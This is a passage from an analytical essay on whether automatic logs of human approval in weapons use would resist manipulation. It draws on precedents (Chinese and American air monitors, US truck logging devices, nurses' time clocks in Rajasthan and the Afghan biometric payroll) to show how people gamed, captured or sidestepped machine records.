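The Ukrainian evidence supports part of this. The BBC reported that a large screen in Fedorov's office showed dozens of live feeds from drones at the front, and he said that when officials change the point values, "we can see how motivation changes". But he was then minister of digital transformation, a civilian outside the chain of command, and the BBC does not describe him pressuring any crew. His remark shows that central officials can steer units by changing rewards and watch the response, but not that the live feeds themselves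 made anyone less careful.

Defenders of logs can reply that records protect subordinates. Bird and Lukomski argue that a recording lets a reviewer see the situation as the decision-maker saw it, which can protect soldiers from false accusations. They are thinking mainly of accusations by the enemy, but a log that stored orders could also protect a soldier from his own superiors by showing that he had objected or that a general had overruled him.

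The Osprey case partly supports this argument. The tape contained Leberman's instructions to his Marines, and none of the eight men the Corps charged was an enlisted mechanic. But somebody had to record him secretly and send the tape to Washington. Official records would have protected the mechanics only if those records had included his instructions and he had been unable to remove them.

Even a complete record might not have shown whether Leberman's superiors were responsible. Investigators searched more than 219,000 e-mails and found no order to him from above. He may have misjudged what his superiors wanted, or they may have made it clear without leaving a message, for example by asking why the rate was still so low. The inspector general could establish that Leberman felt pressure, but the written record did not show that anyone was responsible for it.

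Command pressure therefore affects logged systems too, and by default a log probably helps the headquarters more than the subordinate. The headquarters usually owns the system, decides what it records and sees the results first. An army could reduce that advantage by recording its headquarters as closely as its reviewers. The log would include quotas, staffing levels and changes to thresholds, each with a name and a time. It would also store refusals, and a superior who overruled one would have to enter the order himself. The reviewer could keep a sealed copy with an inspector general.

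Commanders in combat need to know at once which targets their officers have approved, but not how many minutes each officer took. Those times could go straight to the inspector general, who could use them to find rushed reviews without giving a commander a list of slow reviewers. A general who knows that his orders are recorded could still press for faster approvals in conversation, for example by remarking over dinner that one battalion seems to be falling behind.

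## What happened where machine records replaced self-reports

No armed force appears to have published figures on human control from both before and after it introduced automatic logs, so nobody knows how much the logs would change those figures. The nearest comparisons are records of air quality in China and the United States, American truck drivers' hours, Indian nurses' attendance, and the Afghan army and police payroll. In each case, a device or database was supposed to replace or check figures that people had a reason to distort.

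### A 35% jump in China's air pollution

Until about 2012, Chinese cities reported their own "Blue Sky Days", and economists found signs of manipulation around the qualifying cut-off. China then set pollution targets and, between 2013 and 2015, built about 1,500 automated monitoring stations in 367 cities, according to seminar slides from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER, 2026).

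Cities automated their pollution monitoring on different dates, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used those dates to test the earlier figures. Switching on a new monitor does not make the air dirtier, so if reported pollution jumps that day, and this happens in many cities on different dates, the earlier reports were probably too low. They made 654 such comparisons for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). Reported concentrations rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

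If a city reported 100 units of pollution just before automation and 135 just after, its earlier figures had left out about 26% of the pollution. The change varied a lot between cities. Reported pollution rose in more than 70% of them, and the rise was statistically significant in 33, according to the American Economic Association, which concludes that manipulation was widespread.

Part of the jump could have come from the change of equipment, since a new instrument may read higher than an old one. But Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was worse in poorer cities, and a difference between instruments probably wouldn't depend on a city's income. They also found that online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that residents had believed the old figures and protected themselves too little.

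This is the best evidence that automatic recording can correct a falsified number. City officials still had targets to meet, but they could no longer appear to meet them simply by falsifying the number.

Local governments may have found another way to influence the readings after a later reform transferred the stations from them to outside firms chosen by the central government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought significantly more from the firm assigned to monitor them. There may be an innocent reason, since a firm that has just opened an office in a city may win other work there. However, the ABFER slides describe the reform leading to the contracts and the contracts leading to underreporting, which fits collusion better. The study is recent, so other researchers have had little time to test it.

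If the result holds up, a formally independent monitor is unlikely to stay independent when it can sell to the party it monitors. Firms able to build and service recorders for weapons would often already sell equipment to the defence ministry they would be monitoring. A rule against such sales would help, but in a small country it might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

### Monitors that stopped when the air was bad

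Local governments in the United States cannot easily invent air monitor readings, but a monitor records nothing while it is off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, began with a Jersey City monitor suspected of having been deliberately shut down during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. Because equipment breaks, one gap in the data doesn't prove a deliberate shutdown, so they looked for a pattern.

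A county that forecasts bad air issues a public alert, so Mu and colleagues checked whether monitors were more likely to be off on alert days. In Jersey City, the monitor's sampling rate was 33% lower on those days. If the monitor would normally have recorded 30 days above a legal limit, and all of them were alert days, it would have recorded only about 20, even though every reading in its file would have been correct.

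The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country. A test with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 65 of 1,300 monitors even if none had been gamed, so they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. They found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas, a small part of the country. This does not prove intent in every case, because hot weather, for example, can bring both smog and equipment failures.

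A weapons auditor could borrow this test. Before a planned attack, staff usually estimate the harm to civilians. If recorders fail in 2% of attacks with a low estimate and 12% of attacks with a high one, the auditor could infer that the force preferred not to record the attacks it expected to harm more civilians. This might work better than waiting for complaints, because the estimate exists before anyone knows how the attack turned out. But the test would stop working once planners understood it, because they would then have a reason to lower their estimates.

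A monitor can take every scheduled reading and still produce misleading data. Under the Clean Air Act, some monitors sample the air only once every six days, on a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the days in between. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary clean-up. Because the air really was cleaner on those days, the average calculated from them understated overall pollution.

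A force that knew which weeks an inspector would sample could likewise behave unusually well in those weeks, and its logs would still be accurate. This is another reason for inspectors to choose the sample only after the force has sealed its records.

Mu and colleagues consider estimating missing readings from the surrounding monitors, or measuring the air from above with remote sensing. Estimation makes sense because pollution drifts across a city. It has no equivalent for weapons, because an auditor can infer almost nothing about an unrecorded attack from a well-reviewed one on the same day.

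### Truck drivers who kept to their hours

American truck drivers may drive only a limited number of hours before they must rest. Many used to write those hours in paper logbooks, until a federal mandate required electronic devices that connect to the engine and record when the truck is moving. The Department of Transportation estimated in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas.

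According to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, the researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller combined millions of driver inspections with all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They could compare small carriers, which mostly had to install electronic logging devices because of the mandate, with large carriers, which had largely adopted them already.

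The devices achieved their immediate purpose. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations of the hours rules fell by roughly 36% soon after the mandate, and by more than 50% once regulators enforced it strictly. Drivers could hide violations from inspectors in paper logs, so better recording might have raised the number, as it did with pollution in China. Since the number fell, many drivers probably did stop driving excessive hours.

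Crashes did not fall. Independent owner-operators had 11.6% more accidents, and carriers with two to 20 trucks had 9% more, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for unsafe driving rose for carriers of every size, but rose more for the small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before.

Scott's explanation is that drivers tried to work faster because the mandate had made them less productive. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours at 55 miles an hour but wrote down 11 hours, the limit. Once a device records his hours accurately, he has to average 60 miles an hour to cover the same distance within the limit. If he is paid by the mile, he now has a reason to speed.

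One critic interviewed by CCJ, a trucking magazine, disputes the part about speeding but not the findings on crashes. He had seen speeding violations decline, and he credits systems that fleets often install with the logging devices to report a truck's speed to the office. Both sides may be right about different firms, since large fleets have an office that watches the speed data and owner-operators don't. The study also ends in September 2018, and Balthrop said only that the mandate did not "immediately" reduce accidents. Drivers and customers may have adjusted their schedules since.

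Regulators wanted fewer tired drivers and fewer deaths, but they measured drivers' hours because a machine can record them. That part of the problem improved, but the rest may have got worse, much as the economics of jobs with several tasks would predict. A minimum review time for weapons could do similar harm if officers made up the lost minutes by shortening the intelligence work before the review.

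### The nurses' clocks in Rajasthan

In a survey from 2002 and 2003, government health centres in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan were closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports the results of the district's attempt to change this with a tamper-resistant clock.

Seva Mandir, a local charity, placed password-protected time-stamping machines in randomly chosen centres. On monitored days the nurse had to stamp and sign a register on the wall three times. The charity sent the results to the health administration, which was supposed to cut the pay of any nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month, and to suspend her if she did so for a second month.

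The charity monitored the nurse every Monday at 33 single-nurse centres. Another 39 single-nurse centres had no machine and served as a comparison, although their nurses also had orders to be at work on Mondays. The researchers judged the result from unannounced visits rather than from the register. Their visitors took a time-stamped photograph of the centre and of the nurse, if they could find her.

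| Period | Nurse present on Mondays, with a clock | Nurse present on Mondays, without one |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | About 25% | About 35% |

The early gain in attendance was large and extended to days when nobody was monitoring. But by the end of the experiment, nurses with a clock were less likely to be at work than nurses without one. In a parallel experiment, which monitored additional nurses on yearly contracts three days a week, attendance also rose at first, but almost none of the gain remained by the end.

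The clocks kept recording correctly whenever a nurse used them, but the number of days on which she didn't have to use them changed. Days spent on official meetings, surveys or immunization work were exempt and counted as days present. A nurse who missed six of ten monitored days lost pay, but if her supervisor accepted that she had spent two of those six on a survey, she was counted as missing only four and lost nothing.

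Exempt days became more common as the scheme went on, so the official records showed fewer days of attendance but no more days of absence. The extra exempt days were for work in the villages, where nobody could check whether the nurse had gone, while official meetings had not become more frequent. An auditor who read only the register would have thought the nurses had become busier.

Nurses also used broken machines to avoid stamping. A nurse whose machine had failed did not have to stamp until the charity repaired it, which it could not do unless she was there to meet the repairer. Banerjee and colleagues saw machines that looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses had told the charity that they would do this. From September 2007, a nurse had to take a broken machine to a nearby office herself and collect it within three days. This sensible change came after the experiment's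 gains had vanished.

One nurse can break a clock, but an exemption needs a supervisor to grant or tolerate it. The head of the district had wanted the scheme, so the health officials below him probably could not refuse it, but they had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Cancelling a rule that required people to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing, so it was easier to keep the rule and excuse the absences. Since everybody had followed the procedures, the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone. J-PAL concludes in *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* that officials quickly undermine such schemes if they have any discretion over how to apply them.

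"Any discretion" may be an overstatement, because some nurses did have to immunize children. But Seva Mandir's experience with its own schools supports the point about superiors. The charity employed the teachers, wanted them in the classroom and based its incentives on attendance, and it halved their 40% absence rate. However, the teachers worked for a charity, while the nurses worked for the government and some had tenure, so the employers' attitudes cannot fully explain the difference in results.

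Better attendance also helped less than the district had hoped, because the number of patients did not rise even while more nurses were coming to work. An open centre had fewer than one patient at any moment, on average. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have given up on public clinics, may have needed longer to notice the change, or may not have wanted the care on offer.

In a weapons log, entries such as "recorder fault", "link jammed" and "self-defence" could serve the same purpose as exempt days, so an auditor should track how often superiors accept them.

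### The Afghan army's biometric payroll

The United States paid most of the cost of Afghanistan's army and police, but for years it did not know how many soldiers and police officers there were. Commanders self-reported the number of men in their units, and money depended on those counts. Some of the men were "ghosts", who existed only on paper so that somebody could collect their salaries.

SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015), an audit by the American special inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, warned that weaknesses in the attendance data could lead to pay for days nobody had worked. At one site in Herat, the auditors found a roster with check marks, apparently all made by one person, where soldiers should have signed. Stars and Stripes (2015) reported that in some commands up to a third of a unit's supposed strength was missing when the auditors visited.

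In 2016 the Pentagon hired a contractor to build the Afghan Personnel and Pay System. The system was to match each person to a biometric record and an authorized post, take in attendance data and calculate pay. In May 2019 the American command that funded the Afghan forces began using it to report their strength.

| Date | Basis of the figure | Army and police |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Reports by the Afghan forces | 314,242 |
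| Early 2019 | Reports by the Afghan forces | About 306,800 |
| May 2019 | People enrolled in the pay system | 272,465 |
| Third quarter of 2019 | People enrolled in the pay system | 253,850 |

The switch to machine records removed about 34,000 people, or 11%, from the count in one quarter. SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2019) has the figures up to May, and USAID OIG (2019), the inspector general of the American aid agency, has the final figure. The American command described the new numbers as the most accurate so far, according to SIGAR (2019).

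The command said it could not call the missing 34,000 ghosts because it did not know why the Afghan figures were higher. Slow enrolment probably explains part of the gap. In February 2019, only 69% of Afghan-reported police officers had records complete enough to be paid through the system, compared with 91% of soldiers. Most of those who dropped out of the count in May were police. By July 2020 the command put the gap at 58,478 and had no confidence that it could ever resolve it, according to Task & Purpose.

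#### What people still typed in

The new system was only partly automated. Soldiers gave their fingerprints at enrolment, but the biometric database had no electronic link to the pay system, so staff copied each soldier's biometric number across by hand. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) found a record with a fake number, which the system had accepted because it could not verify the number. In April 2019 both Afghan ministries were still preparing their payrolls manually.

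The Americans had also been receiving unreliable reports about the system itself, which was supposed to end self-reporting. The contract required a link to the biometric database. The official who supervised the contractor knew that the contractor could not build the link, but he still reported in his monthly checklists that the work was going ahead as required.

Daily attendance remained a self-report. SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) explains that army units sent it in manually until September 2019, after which staff at the defence ministry typed it into the system. A genuine fingerprint proved only that a man had once enrolled, not that he was still alive or at his post. In 2019, SIGAR's agents learned of a scheme in which conspirators kept police officers on the payroll after the officers had resigned, been dismissed or been killed, and split their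 salaries.

To make enrolment easier, the command cut the number of details a record needed from 20 to seven or eight. It argued that this would not encourage fraud because it had kept the most important ones. SIGAR later found two people recorded as born in 1900 and one recorded as joining the army in 2050. Among 175,195 records, 7,100 had duplicate national identity numbers and another 1,009 had invalid ones, such as "X" or a row of zeros. Many of these entries may have been typing errors rather than ghost soldiers, but a system that accepts an enlistment date of 2050 would not stop careful fraud.

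#### Paying around the system

Even an accurate database would not have controlled these payments, because the Americans often made them without using it. From late 2018 to late 2020, the command paid more than $191.9 million in defence ministry salaries that it had calculated outside the system. In November 2019, for instance, it multiplied an average of $487.79 by the 180,000 people it expected to be registered, and sent $87.8 million for two months' pay. It paid a further $40.1 million that the system's reports did not support. SIGAR calls the total of $232 million questionable, which does not mean that it was stolen.

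The Pentagon had reasons for paying people who were not registered in the system. Afghan law entitled some soldiers to pay before the system could register them, and a soldier who goes unpaid because of a clerk's mistake may go home. Officials told SIGAR that one $32.4 million payment for unregistered people may have been meant to protect morale or avoid bad publicity. They also said that the command was badly understaffed and that its people kept rotating out of the country.

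The Afghan finance ministry could change the payroll after it left the system, and the Americans could not detect this as long as the total stayed the same. According to the Pentagon's comments, Afghan officials delayed a link that would have closed this gap because it would have removed "the most productive corruption stream within the pay process".

The two governments did not agree to link the pay system with the biometric database until February 2021, and they had not finished when the Afghan state collapsed in August. The Pentagon says that it had been comparing the databases by hand every month and that a biometric recheck had removed more than 20,000 people. It gave SIGAR no documents to support this, and both databases were destroyed during the withdrawal. A sealed copy in another country would have let someone test the claim.

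Nobody knows how many men the Afghan government had in 2021. A former finance minister put the number at 40,000 to 50,000 and said at least 80% of the force were ghosts, while the governor of Balkh province estimated 50,000 to 100,000, according to a later SIGAR study reported by Task & Purpose. Both men were describing a collapsing army, and as politicians on the losing side they may have wanted to blame the ministry's books. The duplicates and blanks that SIGAR found could not by themselves account for that many ghosts, but checking a database cannot reveal a ghost whose record is complete.

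SIGAR concluded that the defence ministry's strength figures were unreliable and misrepresented what the force could do, and Pentagon officials agreed that they were unreliable. In its last report, SIGAR (2026) notes that the Afghan forces collapsed quickly even though the United States had appropriated nearly $90 billion for security assistance. An accurate payroll would not have prevented the collapse, but it might have helped the forces' funders see it coming.

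### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Who controlled the device | Whether it measured what mattered | Whether superiors wanted the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese air monitors | Cities at first, then outside firms | Largely, since it measured the pollution itself | The central government apparently did |
| American air monitors | Local governments could leave gaps | Yes, but only while the monitor was running | Some local governments apparently did not |
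| Truck logs | Drivers and carriers, subject to inspection | Only in part, since hours stood in for safety | Federal regulators did |
| Nurses' clocks | A charity, though nurses could break them | Only in part, since attendance is not care | The head of the district did, but health officials did not |
| Afghan pay system | Ministry staff entered most of the data | Only in part, since enrolment is not presence | Auditors did, but many officials did not |

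These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of each condition, but control of the device seems to have mattered less than one might expect. An outside charity ran the nurses' clocks and protected them with passwords, yet the scheme failed. The truck logs were kept in the cabs of the drivers they monitored, yet compliance with the hours rules improved. It improved most when regulators began to enforce the rules strictly, whereas nurses' attendance in Rajasthan fell as the pay cuts dwindled.

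Superiors who want accurate information can get much of it from a machine, but only about what the machine measures. The Chinese stations worked so well partly because pollution is a physical substance and its measured level was what people cared about. Officials were willing to enforce the truck logs, but crashes still did not fall as expected.

A force that adopts machine logs will probably see its figures get worse at first. Reported pollution in China rose by 35% and the reported size of the Afghan forces fell by 11%, although actual pollution and troop numbers had not suddenly changed. If a force's reported approval rate dropped from 99% to 88% when logging began, critics might say that control had deteriorated, and a minister might scrap the logs. Running both systems side by side for a few months would show how much of the drop came from the change in recording.

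### How far this applies to weapons

Some of the favourable conditions could also hold in war. A weapon can record its release automatically, as a monitoring station records dust, so falsified times and invented attacks should become much rarer, as falsified pollution readings did. An army can also lock the recorder and have people outside the unit maintain it. Within a state, a defence minister who wants honest figures has some of the power over a brigade that Beijing had over a city.

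No authority has that power over states, as Beijing does over Chinese cities. If a government reported its human-control figures to other countries, an international body could publish its doubts, but it could not dock a general's pay or replace him. Foreign donors had more leverage in Afghanistan, where they were paying the salaries, but they kept sending money to people who were not in the database because they needed the army to keep fighting. An ally that depends on another country's troops might tolerate false logs for the same reason.

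The approval is a recordable act that stands in for something harder to observe, like driving hours or a nurse's stamp. The trucks and clinics are therefore better precedents for it than the dust monitoring, and they give less reason for optimism.

Missing records are also harder to spot in weapons logs, because attacks follow no schedule. An air monitor takes samples at set times and a nurse is due every Monday, so anyone who knows the schedule can see a gap. A night with no entries in a weapons log may look like a night without attacks, unless the auditor has a separate count of munitions.

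The researchers could also check the records against other evidence. Zou used satellite data, Banerjee's team had unannounced visitors with cameras, and the truck study used crash reports. Without the visits, the nurses' register would have made the scheme look like a modest success. An inspector general could make unannounced visits to a targeting cell and watch how officers review their cases. That would probably reveal more than adding another column to the log, though the inspector would not see the same thing in every attack, and officers would be more careful while being watched.

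A 35% shift in an average is easy to see when there are thousands of readings before and after a date, even if nobody knows which readings were false. Investigating an unlawful attack is harder because investigators need to know whether the record of that particular attack is false.

Most of these results exist because outsiders could obtain the data. University economists tested 1,300 American monitors by comparing their records with public alerts issued by local governments. Engagement logs will be secret, and so will the estimates of civilian harm that researchers could compare them with. An army's own statisticians could run the same tests, but the commanders whose records looked suspicious might outrank them.
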